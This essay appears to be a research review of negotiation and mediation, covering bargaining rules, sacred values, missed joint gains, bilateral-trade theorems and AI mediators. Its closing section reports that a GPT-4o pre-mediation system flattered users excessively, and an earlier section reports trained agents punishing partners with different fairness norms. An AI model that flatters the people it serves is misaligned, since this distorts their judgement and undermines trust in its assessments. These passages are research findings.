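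*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists five properties that people might want from such a rule, and each of the four rules lacks at least one. The Nash rule can leave a party worse off when the available payoffs improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's choice between two deals can depend on a third deal that nobody picks. The other two rules depend on comparing the parties' units of payoff.

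These rules do exclude some outcomes. If the two scales are comparable and both fallbacks are zero, no efficient rule that ignores the parties' identities would give A 80 and B 36, because the frontier also contains a deal that gives A 36 and B 87. Under that deal, one party still gets 36 and the other gets more than 80. But this test doesn't exclude any deal on the frontier that gives A between 50 and 61.8, and the parties could argue over that range indefinitely.

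The same choice arises with real preferences. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in the spring of 2022, before the attack of October 7, 2023 and the war that followed. They described eight elements of a peace deal, such as settlements and water rights, each of which could change or stay as it was, giving 256 possible deals. Respondents ranked eight of the deals and then placed the status quo in their ranking. The researchers estimated that both publics, on average, preferred 55 of these 256 deals to the status quo.

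The deal that scored highest on Nash's criterion combined Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people with free movement, open access to holy sites and a mutual release of prisoners. Israel would have continued to build settlements, and there would have been no independent Palestinian state. Nash's criterion measures gains relative to the status quo, so it cannot account for a claim that the status quo is itself unjust.

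Deals that shared the gains about equally changed only two or three of the eight elements. One of them included a Palestinian state, but both publics on average preferred another deal with recognition, free movement and access to holy sites. A mediator that looked only for equal gains could therefore recommend a deal that leaves both sides worse off than another would.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

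Negotiation manuals often advise people to settle such questions with objective criteria. Luban doubts that this is enough, because there is usually more than one criterion and neither side will want to use one under which it gains little. The two sides can then get stuck on which criterion to use.

Stastny and colleagues studied how this problem could arise between AI agents that different companies train separately and then deploy to deal with each other. In their simplest game, two agents each choose option B or option S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent trained to maximize the total will choose B, and one trained to help whoever is worse off will choose S. Tossing a coin to choose between the two options would give them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the best result on Nash's criterion.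 All three approaches are defensible, but an agent that follows one can fail to coordinate with an agent that follows another.

The researchers trained agents with two learning methods that tend to produce cooperation, then paired agents from separate training runs. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents typically still cooperated. In games like the one with options B and S, performance fell slightly when both agents had learned the same idea of fairness and sharply when they had learned different ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some agents treated a partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

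Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable fairness rules instead of one. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again from its own set. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either of two rules will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A mediator that always accommodated the less flexible party would reward stubbornness in the same way.

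The experiments show that two agents can both be willing to cooperate and know that a better outcome exists, yet still get nothing because they disagree about fairness. A mediator could help by proposing one rule to both, but each party would have to accept a rule that may favor the other. The experiments used small agents in simple games, and each agent knew the other's payoffs, so the results cannot show how often today's language models would fail to agree.

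### Sacred values

The bargaining rules assume that people would give up some of one thing for enough of another. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found many people who say they would not. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers called people moral absolutists if they rejected any trade, no matter how much it would benefit their people. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, as were about 80 percent of the refugees about the right of return.

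The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise, which for settlers might be a withdrawal from 99 percent of the West Bank. The second added a material benefit, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the other side also gave up something sacred, such as the Palestinian claim to a right of return.

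The added benefit made participants who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In some of the experiments, the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money. A mediator who tells absolutists how much they stand to gain may therefore harden their opposition, even if the gain is real.

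Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds of intense anger or disgust by about half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters among absolutist settlers. Participants did not seem to think the concessions made the deal more likely to work, so greater confidence in the deal probably does not explain the change.

The findings of Ginges and colleagues do not show that symbolic concessions offer both sides a gain that material bargaining misses. Israelis and Palestinians reacted less angrily to similar exchanges, in which Israel gave up the West Bank and Palestinians gave up the right of return, than to deals in which only their own side gave something up. But the researchers did not ask whether anyone preferred these exchanges to no deal, and people can be less outraged by an agreement without being better off with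 it.

Symbolic concessions can also be painful for the side that makes them. One experiment presented refugees with a deal in which Israel recognized the historic legitimacy of the right of return without letting refugees settle there. In one of the settler experiments, that same recognition was the painful compromise, even though Israel would not have had to absorb any refugees. A statement that eases one side's objections can thus violate the other's sacred values. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod suggest that reframing such values can help overcome barriers to a settlement. That would make both sides better off only if both could accept the new wording.

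Researchers disagree about how far sacred values rule out ordinary bargaining. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of related research, concludes that business-like negotiations would likely fail in intractable conflicts. Yet Cavatorta and colleagues found that 95 percent of Palestinians and 75 percent of Israelis ranked at least one of the deals they saw above the status quo. Some people who say they would never compromise may accept a package that includes a compromise. These results are hard to compare with those of Ginges and colleagues, who sampled groups with unusually strong commitments. Cavatorta and colleagues also assumed that people can trade one element of a deal for another, and their averages may hide people who will not.

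Many disputes that people argue in terms of values are less absolute. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, had 253 people play the manager of a travel company that must agree with another company on four of twelve hotel sites. Half of the participants learned that their company wanted certain sites because it was committed to sustainability, and the rest that its customers liked nightlife. Some in each group also read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative. Everyone then negotiated with a simulated partner, which rejected everything but the best joint outcome and eventually proposed it if the participant had not.

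Among participants who reached that outcome, the advice raised the satisfaction of those negotiating over values from 4.79 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. It made no significant difference to those negotiating over nightlife, who were already more satisfied. The advice did not lead the people negotiating over values to propose better trades. On a measure where a score above 1 means that a participant's offers increased the joint total, they averaged 0.71 without the advice and 0.67 with it. They also offered more compromise sites that neither company wanted than the nightlife group did.

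The experiment shows that people can overlook a joint gain when they see a dispute as a matter of principle. Participants in the sustainability condition thought a solution that satisfied both sides was less likely than participants in the nightlife condition did. The experiment cannot show that value conflicts contain joint gains, because the researchers built one into the task. They gave every site a score, and participants could trade sustainability for other things at known rates.

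A real dispute between a company that wants to protect nature and one that wants to protect local traditions may well contain a similar gain, since some sites could serve both goals, but a dispute over whether to build any hotels in a nature reserve may not. A mediator would have to find out which kind of dispute it faces. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide because, in this experiment, a few paragraphs of advice made people happier with an agreement that had the same terms.

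## How often joint gains exist and how often people miss them

How much a mediator can add depends on how often a dispute contains a joint gain and how often the parties would miss it on their own. If 60 of 100 disputes contain a joint gain and the parties find it in 45 of them, they miss a quarter of the joint gains. But someone who reads all 100 agreements will see only the 45 gains the parties found, and cannot tell whether the other 55 disputes had no joint gain or had one that nobody noticed.

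Experimenters avoid this problem because they set the payoffs themselves and so know what the parties could have achieved. We therefore have good evidence about how often people miss joint gains in the laboratory. The evidence about how often such gains exist is much weaker and comes mostly from lawyers and mediators describing their own cases.

### The fixed-pie assumption

Fixed-pie perception is the assumption that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reported two studies in which most negotiators began with this assumption. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, also by Thompson and Hastie, found it in negotiators' numerical estimates, their answers on rating scales and what they said while thinking aloud.

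The assumption can lead to two different mistakes. One is a fixed-sum error. In the iron, coal and sulfur task, a buyer who cares most about iron may assume that the seller does too, and so never offer to trade iron for coal. The other is an incompatibility error, which is failing to notice that both sides want the same outcome, such as when the city planner and the developer prefer the same inspector. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors were apparently unrelated, so a mediator that taught people to look for trades might do little to help them notice what they already agree on.

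Many negotiators correct this assumption as they talk. In the 1990 studies, most of the learning happened within the first few minutes, and people who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than people who learned late. Skill may explain part of that difference, since someone who reads people well may also bargain well. If most learning happens this early, a mediator can probably give the most help to people who still hold the assumption after those first minutes.

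People outside the laboratory have even stated the fixed-pie assumption as a principle. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) quotes Floyd Spence, an American congressman who opposed a nuclear arms treaty during the Cold War. Spence reasoned that the Soviets would accept only a treaty that was good for them, and that such a treaty could not be good for the United States.

Bazerman also describes an experiment that the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger published in 1990. They asked two groups to judge the same arms reduction proposal. An interviewer told the first group, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and let the second think it came from President Reagan. In the first group, 56 percent thought it favored the Soviet Union, compared with 27 percent in the second. Some suspicion is reasonable, because leaders rarely propose terms that harm their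 own country. But the terms were identical, and 28 percent of the first group thought they were equally good for both sides, compared with 45 percent of the second.

### Settling for what neither side wants

The clearest cases of missed gains involve compatible issues, because the parties do not have to trade anything. Bazerman imagines a company that wants to train its employees so it can use them more flexibly, and employees who want the training because it will make their jobs more secure. If each side assumes the other is reluctant, they may agree on less training than both want.

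Thompson and Hrebec (1996) call this the lose-lose effect and review 32 experiments that document it in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*. Their review is usually quoted as finding that about one in five agreements was lose-lose. Bazerman describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated over eight issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the issues, but 39 percent of pairs failed to get that outcome on at least one of them.

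These figures are closer than they look, because the pairs in the simulation had two chances to make the mistake. If pairs missed each compatible issue equally often and independently, 39 percent corresponds to a miss rate of about 22 percent per issue. The average rate could be as low as 19.5 percent, if no pair missed both issues, or as high as 39 percent, if every pair that missed one also missed the other.

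Even when pairs chose what they both wanted, each side often thought it had beaten the other on that issue. Thompson and Hrebec also note that people sometimes settle for less than they could both have had even when they realize their interests are compatible. A mediator could not help those people just by telling them that they agree.

Logrolling has no equally simple miss rate, because negotiators can make only part of a trade. The buyer and seller of iron and coal can each gain $600 by making four exchanges, but a pair that makes only two of them still gains $300 each. The researcher has to choose a cutoff for counting such a pair as having found the trade or missed it.

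How often people miss joint gains also depends on who is negotiating. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team rather than one person. Teams discovered compatible interests and useful trades more often. When a team took part, negotiators exchanged more information and judged more accurately what the other side wanted. Teams of friends judged less accurately and reached fewer integrative agreements than teams of people who were not friends.

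The share of real agreements that are lose-lose may not be one in five. It could be lower, because the parties to a real dispute may already know what they agree on, or higher, because two people who have been suing each other for a year may be less willing than students in a laboratory to believe that they agree on anything.

### Why laboratory tasks cannot show how common joint gains are

These miss rates apply only to negotiations that contain a joint gain. Majer and colleagues surveyed published negotiation tasks, which may not represent negotiations in general. They searched eight journals for articles from 2006 to 2021 and narrowed 359 articles to 39, which yielded 68 tasks. The tasks' conflict strength coefficients ranged from 0.42 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Only a task with a coefficient of exactly 1 has no joint gain beyond the compromise, so the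 typical published task has a substantial one.

But experimenters chose those payoffs, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often real negotiations contain joint gains. A researcher who wants to know whether people find trades has little use for a negotiation over price alone. Majer and colleagues also point out that researchers benefit from using tasks that make agreement easier and tend to reuse familiar ones. One job negotiation, New Recruit, accounts for 15 of the 68 tasks.

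The survey also leaves out some common features of real disputes. The coefficient covers only two parties whose stakes mirror each other, and only two of the 68 tasks gave the parties fallbacks with a numerical value.

Majer and colleagues suggest that researchers could adapt the coefficient outside the laboratory, for example by asking people to keep diaries of their negotiations at work, at home or in politics. This would be useful, but diaries would record the incentives people perceive. If people tend to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want, their diaries will show fewer joint gains than actually exist.

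Classroom exercises create a similar problem. Indisputably's *Problems with Teaching "Integrative" Negotiation* argues that courses focused on interests and creative options mislead law students about what they will see in practice. It says that lawyers in most American civil cases probably just exchange offers and counteroffers about money. This is evidence of how lawyers negotiate, but they could be overlooking agreements that would be better for both sides.

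### The dispute over prevalence

*Getting to Yes*, a 1981 book by Roger Fisher and William Ury, popularized the search for mutual gains. Indisputably's *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy* lists the law professors James White, Gerald Wetlaufer and Russell Korobkin among those who have questioned that emphasis. White complained that the book neglects how people divide value. Fisher reportedly answered that he wrote about the world as he wished it to be, which leaves open how often joint gains exist. Wetlaufer argued in 1996 that opportunities for joint gains are scarcer than advocates of win-win bargaining suggest.

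Korobkin, who wrote *Against Integrative Bargaining* (2008), argued in a talk that few truly integrative deals exist, according to Indisputably's summary of the same title. He also argued that looking for them affects a negotiation only if it changes the worst terms that at least one party would accept, so that there is more value to divide. Including the winter tires in the car sale would meet this condition, because it raised the most the buyer would pay by more than it raised the least the owner would accept. A friendly conversation about why the buyer needs a car might not change either limit.

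Young (2012), in *How to Win a Pie-Eating Contest*, uses a car's floor mats to explain two of Korobkin's reasons. The first is that the buyer can get mats from someone else. Suppose the mats are worth $100 to the buyer and cost the car's seller $40, so including them in the deal seems to create $60 of value. But if a shop sells the same mats for $50, the buyer can already gain $50 by going there, and including them in the deal adds only $10.

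Second, the trade may already be standard in the market. If most buyers value mats at more than they cost, dealers will include them, and individual buyers and salespeople won't have to discover the trade themselves. Young adds that someone has to try a new arrangement before it can become standard. The argument is therefore strongest for goods that people buy and sell every day. It is much weaker for a divorce, since neither parent can go elsewhere for time with their child.

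Bazerman takes nearly the opposite view and says that only a "small percentage" of negotiations are distributive, though he gives no count. He accepts that resources are fixed in athletic competitions, admissions to academic programs and some corporate promotions, but argues that organizations usually negotiate over several things at once, such as delivery, financing, service and timing, which creates room for trades. In a comment in *Menkel-Meadow on the Overemphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*, a teacher of planning and environmental negotiation also considers single-issue negotiations rather rare and notes that the parties can often add an issue.

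Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a law professor who helped develop the problem-solving approach, recalls that she and Fisher often debated with White how many situations were integrative or distributive, which she calls "a contested empirical question". She teaches students to analyze the number of issues, the parties and the scarcity of what they want before choosing how to negotiate.

Another reply is that lawyers and courts define disputes so narrowly that people miss joint gains. Riskin and Welsh (2008), in *Is That All There Is?*, studied mediation in ordinary civil cases, such as claims over injuries, contracts and medical malpractice. They found that lawyers, insurers and mediators usually focus on what would happen in court and how much money each side would pay or accept to avoid going there. People in their first lawsuit rarely get to raise other questions.

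Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a car, and the seller includes the $40 mats to close the deal. Bazerman could call the negotiation integrative because it had more than one issue. Korobkin would say it had almost no integrative potential, because the buyer could have bought the mats elsewhere for $50. A researcher counting nonmonetary terms in the contract would include the mats, while one who asked how the parties negotiated would hear that they exchanged offers about price.

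Supporters and critics of win-win bargaining may also have different baselines in mind. Settling almost any lawsuit can leave both parties better off than going to trial, because it saves them legal costs, as in the dispute over the tenant's deposit. Critics can accept this, because their claim is about whether the parties can do better than a simple payment that avoids the trial. Far fewer lawsuits may offer that kind of gain.

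Looking for joint gains may be worthwhile even if they are rare. One commenter on the summary of Korobkin's talk argues that negotiators who look for joint gains and fail can still bargain over the division, whereas those who assume there are none will find one only by accident. If one dispute in ten contained a joint gain of $10,000, and the parties would find it by looking, they could spend up to $1,000 per dispute on the search and still break even on average. This calculation leaves out the risk that someone who explains what they want in order to find a trade will reveal how badly they want it, which the other side can use against them.

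### Ordinary lawsuits

The most detailed evidence about ordinary lawsuits comes from Heumann and Hyman's *Negotiation Methods and Litigation Settlement Methods in New Jersey* (1997). They mailed a questionnaire to about 2,600 lawyers who handled civil cases, excluding divorces, and received 515 replies. The questionnaire described two ways of negotiating. In positional bargaining, the parties exchange offers and concessions until they agree. In problem-solving, they discuss their underlying needs and make new proposals that might meet those needs.

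On average, the lawyers said that negotiators relied entirely or almost entirely on positional bargaining in 71 percent of cases and on problem-solving in 16 percent, and combined the two in 17 percent. (These total slightly more than 100 because they are averages of separate answers.) Yet 61 percent of the lawyers wanted more problem-solving, and only 4 percent wanted less. Heumann and Hyman warn that some lawyers may have reported what they believed to be common practice instead of what they had seen.

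The lawyers in the survey wanted more problem-solving than they practiced. Heumann and Hyman attributed this less to the pressure to respond in kind to hard bargainers than to other causes, including habit, a limited vocabulary for discussing negotiation, and the time and expense of changing established practices. To test the effect of that pressure, they imagined 100 lawyers, 60 of whom use problem-solving unless their opponent refuses to. Those 60 would see it in about 60 percent of their own cases, far more than the surveyed lawyers reported.

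This conclusion does not follow from the averages. The other 40 lawyers would see no problem-solving, so the average for all 100 would be about 36 percent, close to the 33 percent in the survey. Heumann and Hyman also calculated the 36 percent but set it aside because it described the whole system instead of what an individual lawyer sees. Averaging the individual lawyers' reports gives the same number. A minority of hard bargainers alone could therefore explain why problem-solving was so rare, and its rarity is weak evidence of how many cases contained a joint gain.

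The terms of settlements also suggest that mediation does not regularly uncover nonmonetary solutions. Riskin and Welsh cite a North Carolina survey in which fewer than 12 percent of plaintiffs who settled at a court-ordered mediation conference received anything other than money, compared with nearly 30 percent of those who chose to have a court decide. The difference may partly arise because people who want something other than money are more likely to insist on a ruling. But if mediation regularly uncovered nonmonetary solutions, one would expect more of them in mediated settlements. Other research in North Carolina found that mediated settlements were indistinguishable from those that lawyers negotiated in the usual way.

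Riskin and Welsh also describe a case in which mediators may have missed something important. Donna Sabia sued a Connecticut hospital for herself and her son, who was born with severe brain damage. She and her husband, Tony, needed a lot of money for his care, but they also wanted the other side to acknowledge what they had been through. At the first of two mediations, the family left the room after the introductions. At the second, the parents stayed, and the hospital's lead lawyer, Bill Doyle, concentrated on legal arguments until Tony lost his temper with him. Doyle had grown up with a sibling who needed extensive care. He said years later that he had felt he could not risk showing empathy while representing his client.

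Acknowledgment might have given the Sabias something they valued without increasing the payment. It would have left most of the conflict unresolved, since their lawyers had at one point demanded $15 million from the hospital and a doctor, and the hospital's insurer had offered $5 million. Riskin and Welsh accept that a narrow focus on money suits many people who sue, and say only that some would benefit from a broader focus.

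These surveys suggest that the parties find or look for something beyond a payment in between a tenth and a third of ordinary lawsuits over money. The lower figure counts nonmonetary terms, so it would miss a useful trade over the timing of payments. The higher figure counts any use of problem-solving, even if it produced nothing. The share of cases that contain a joint gain could be higher than either figure.

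### Disputes between people with a shared history

Joint gains seem to be more common when the parties already had a relationship. Golann (2001), in *How mediators can help with relationship repairs*, surveyed 32 mediators about roughly 60 such disputes, of which 44 settled. Nearly two-thirds of the settlements contained integrative terms, so a little under half of all the disputes ended with such terms. The parties could be said to have repaired their relationship in comparatively few settlements.

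Many of the gains must therefore have come from something other than reconciliation. Two business partners who never want to speak again can still benefit from agreeing on who keeps which customers and when one will pay the other for a share of the office. A mediator who treats restored trust as the main sign of a joint gain would miss such a deal.

The two-thirds figure may be too high because mediators were describing their own work. Riskin and Welsh cite a survey about a federal court program in California in which 87 percent of mediators, but only 62 percent of lawyers, said that mediation had helped the parties identify interests and priorities beyond their legal positions. Lawyers might similarly have reported fewer integrative terms than Golann's mediators did. But parties may have missed joint gains in settlements without such terms and in disputes that did not settle. About half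 to two-thirds is a reasonable range for how often mediators report finding an integrative term in these disputes, but the size of the gains is unknown.

Employment disputes also involve people who know each other, but the largest dataset here does not show how often these disputes involve more than a payment. In *Inside the Caucus*, Klerman and Klerman (2015) analyzed one mediator's notes on more than 400 cases, including claims of discrimination and wrongful dismissal. More than 94 percent settled, and the settlements were on average much closer to the defendant's first offer than to the plaintiff's. The mediator, who was one of the two researchers, suggested terms in almost 90 percent of the cases, and more than 99 percent of those settled.

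Such a high settlement rate suggests that nearly all of these disputes had a zone of possible agreement, but the savings in legal costs alone could have created it. Settlements can also include other gains. In a teaching video made by Golann, two lawyers settle a dismissal case by spreading out the payments and giving the former employee temporary consulting work. But we can't tell from the settlement rate how many of the 400 cases included such a trade, or could have.

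In family disputes, joint gains are probably common because the parties have to settle many matters at once. Riskin and Welsh report that court-connected family mediation often covers a broader range of issues than other civil mediation. They suggest this may be because courts lack the resources to supervise parents after the case ends, and hope parents will be more likely to follow a plan they helped write.

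But family agreements are hard to classify. *Indisputably* describes a divorce in which the husband cared about his wife's welfare and the lawyers discussed what each spouse needed. The couple still exchanged three to five offers about how much support she would receive, how long it would last, and who would be responsible for the debts. A researcher could count this as problem-solving, positional bargaining or both, so any percentage for family disputes would depend heavily on the definition.

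Labor negotiations also cover many issues, so some trades are likely even if, as Walton and McKersie thought, wages are a pure conflict of interest. The available evidence here is about how mediators work. Klerman and Klerman cite Deborah Kolb, who observed 16 mediations between unions and employers. State mediators tended to keep the two sides in separate rooms, carry proposals between them and press for concessions, while federal mediators tended to bring them together to negotiate directly. If these methods differ in how often they uncover trades, the number of trades in a contract will depend partly on which kind of mediator the two sides had.

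## Learning what each party wants

To arrange a trade of iron for coal, a mediator has to know which of the two each party cares about more. The parties could tell it, but they often have reasons not to. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out that both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the party that discloses risks being exploited. Their example is a buyer who needs a web domain in time for a product launch. The seller also wants a quick transfer and may offer one if she mentions her deadline. But he may hold out for a higher price instead, so both hide that they are in a hurry.

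Each party can tell a mediator what it wants without the other side finding out, but, as in the car sale, each may gain by misleading the mediator. Suppose the buyer and seller of iron, coal and sulfur each have another offer worth $1,400, and the mediator equally splits whatever they gain over those offers. If both are honest, each makes $2,600. If the seller claims that his other offer is worth $2,000, the mediator will move the sulfur price until he makes $2,900, which is $300 more than he would have made honestly, and the buyer makes $2,300. If both claim to have offers worth $2,700, the mediator will conclude that no deal is possible, and each will end up with $1,400.

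### What private information costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. They considered a seller with one object and a single potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only a range for what it is worth to the other. If the two ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

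The proof covers every possible procedure. Whatever the rules are, a mediator could instead ask both parties for their true values in confidence, work out how each would have bargained under those rules, and announce the same result. Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by bargaining differently under the original rules. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which honesty is each party's best strategy.

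Some procedures remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they cost money. For example, the mediator could charge the buyer only what the object is worth to the seller, and pay the seller what it is worth to the buyer. Neither could then improve their own price by exaggerating. But if the object is worth $700 to the buyer and $500 to the seller, the buyer pays $500, the seller receives $700, and someone else has to supply the $200 difference.

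The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a negotiation in which the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for $1,200. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, they don't trade.

Honesty is a poor strategy here. If a seller whose cost is $300 asked for exactly $300, she could ask for slightly more and lose only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, while getting a better price on all the others. The buyer has the same reason to bid low. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, they choose:

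**seller's price = ⅔ × cost + ¼**

**buyer's price = ⅔ × value + 1/12**

In dollars, a seller with a cost of $300 asks for $500. A buyer who values the object at $540 bids $460, so the two do not trade, although a sale would have gained them $240 in total. A buyer who values it at $660 bids $540, and they trade at $520. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least ¼, or $300.

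A sale would benefit both parties half the time, but Crawford (2015) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that it happens only 28 percent of the time in this equilibrium. The average gain is 9/64, compared with a possible 1/6. The parties miss 44 percent of the worthwhile sales but still realize about 84 percent of the possible gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable.

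Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidized, voluntary procedure can do better on average in this example. A mediator could get honest answers and the same result by promising to propose a sale only if the reported gap is at least $300. But it would have to withhold sales with smaller gains, even when it knew those gains existed. If it proposed those sales anyway, parties would learn to expect this and exaggerate again. If the mediator's owner judged it by the number of settlements, it would have a strong reason to break the promise.

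The buyer and seller would lose more if a broker controlled the only channel for trade and kept the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the broker's most profitable rule is to allow a sale only if the buyer values the item at least ½, or $600, more than the seller does. Under that rule, trade would produce only half of the possible gain, and the broker would keep part of it.

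A simpler option is to name one price, such as $600, and ask each party in private to accept or refuse it. Neither can gain by lying, because their answers cannot change the price. In this example, $600 would achieve 75 percent of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can always achieve at least half of the possible gain if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

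Real people may do better or worse than these calculations suggest. Crawford replaced the perfectly calculating traders with people who reason only a step or two ahead. Traders who treat the other side's price as random bargain harder and trade only 12.5 percent of the time. Traders who expect to meet such hard bargainers exaggerate less and trade about 35 percent of the time, which is better than the equilibrium only because they are wrong about each other.

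### What a mediator can and cannot change

A mediator who only carries messages doesn't change the parties' incentives. Fey and Ramsay (2010) examine this problem in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, where parties who fail to agree may fight. In a version of their example, two countries dispute a territory. The first has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it a tenth of the territory's value. It makes a single demand, and the second country either accepts or goes to war. War would cost the second country either a tenth or half of the territory's value, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which.

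The second country expects to get 50 percent of the value from a war if its costs are low, and 10 percent if they are high. The first country could demand half the territory and be sure of getting it. If it demands 90 percent, it has an even chance of getting that and an even chance of a war worth 30 percent to it, for an average of 60 percent. So it takes the gamble, and half the time there is a war that both countries could have avoided.

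Suppose a mediator asks the second country about its costs and passes on the answer. A country with high costs would keep 10 percent of the territory if it told the truth and 50 percent if it claimed its costs were low. It would therefore lie, the first country would expect this, and the risk of war would stay the same. If the mediator kept the answer to itself, the second country could safely be honest, but the first would still learn nothing.

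Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds for a broad class of such disputes. The parties can reach the same outcomes by talking directly as through a mediator, however biased the mediator is or however many private meetings it holds. The proof assumes that either side can always choose to fight, that the mediator knows only what the parties tell it, and that it cannot reward or punish them. The parties in these disputes are uncertain about the cost of fighting, so the result does not settle what happens when each is unsure which issues the other cares about. Fey and Ramsay accept that a mediator can help in some situations where the parties need to coordinate.

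Evidence from real conflicts is roughly consistent with this theory. A study by Burcu Savun estimated that mediators with no independent information had a 1.4 percent chance of success, compared with 39.7 percent for those with a lot. Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the countries in the dispute, which may also give the mediator more leverage. In a laboratory experiment, 212 students took part in a simulated border dispute. Mediators who only relayed messages and acted as a sounding board did not increase the parties' benefits. They did make agreement more likely, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

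The easiest assumption to change is that a mediator knows only what the parties tell it. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments intelligence and war-game results suggesting that neither would benefit from a war. In the car sale, a mediator could ask to see the dealer's written offer. Hale and Gratch found that their AI mediator asked parties to substantiate their claims more often than human mediators did. Asking for evidence helps a mediator check fallbacks that are documented, but not how much a party wants an apology.

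A mediator may also be able to add a second issue to the negotiation. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the 1983 analysis from one object to two. Suppose two neighbors each own one of two adjoining plots, which are worth more together than apart. Either neighbor may be willing to pay more for the other's plot than the other would accept for it, and fully efficient trade can then be possible. If one neighbor owns both plots, fully efficient trade is impossible. Whether a second issue helps therefore depends on who owns what at the start.

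An outside donor could also get around the theorem by paying the subsidy, but in the buyer and seller example it would have to average 1/6, as much as the whole gain from trade. The original theorem assumes that people's willingness to pay doesn't depend on how much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade can be possible when it does.

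A mediator who takes away the right to refuse becomes an arbitrator. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that economists had already designed efficient procedures that give people reason to report their values honestly and need no subsidy, but some people who know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. These procedures could work for parties who commit before they learn their values, for example through an arbitration clause in a contract.

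The theorem also assumes that the parties already know their own values. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets the parties separately, helps them gradually discover what a settlement is worth to them, and proposes terms along the way. In the model, this always makes an efficient settlement possible, whereas a one-step procedure does not. A plausible reason is that people have less to hide while they are still working out what they want. If so, interviews that help people understand their own interests could achieve something that relaying messages does not.

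### A system that interviews each party

Human mediators often prepare the parties separately before a joint session. This is called pre-mediation, and many mediators skip it because it takes time. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent had no substantive conversation beforehand in civil cases and 61 percent had none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a system to do this preparation, with four modules that all run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

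The prediction module estimates 11 things about the user from the conversation, such as which issues matter most and whether the user is cooperative or competitive, with a confidence score for each. The dialogue module uses these estimates to draft a short reply. The dialogue module works through eight phases that cover topics including preferences, possible trade-offs and how the other parties might see things. Its instructions forbid it to offer solutions.

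The critic module checks each reply before the user sees it and can send it back, for example because it contains two questions or repeats an earlier one. When the conversation ends, the summary module writes a report for a human mediator that describes the user's interests and emotional concerns and suggests what to focus on in the joint session. Bergen and Kraus separated these tasks partly because earlier research found that language models are poor at critiquing their own work.

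In a test of the system, 38 students each prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system for 8 to 10 minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. The scenario allowed for trades, but the system had no information about what the roommates wanted. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the roommates.

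The prediction module inferred what the students wanted more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.61, which is 36 percent lower than the humans' 0.95. However, the humans also had to run the conversation, while the module only made predictions. The students also had no reason to mislead anyone, because no negotiation followed, so the result is evidence only that a language model can understand people who are trying to be understood.

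The system also agreed with people too readily. About 36.6 percent of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9 percent of the human mediators', and users often called it "too positive". The critic module rejected only 2.6 percent of the drafts, probably because each compliment looked harmless by itself.

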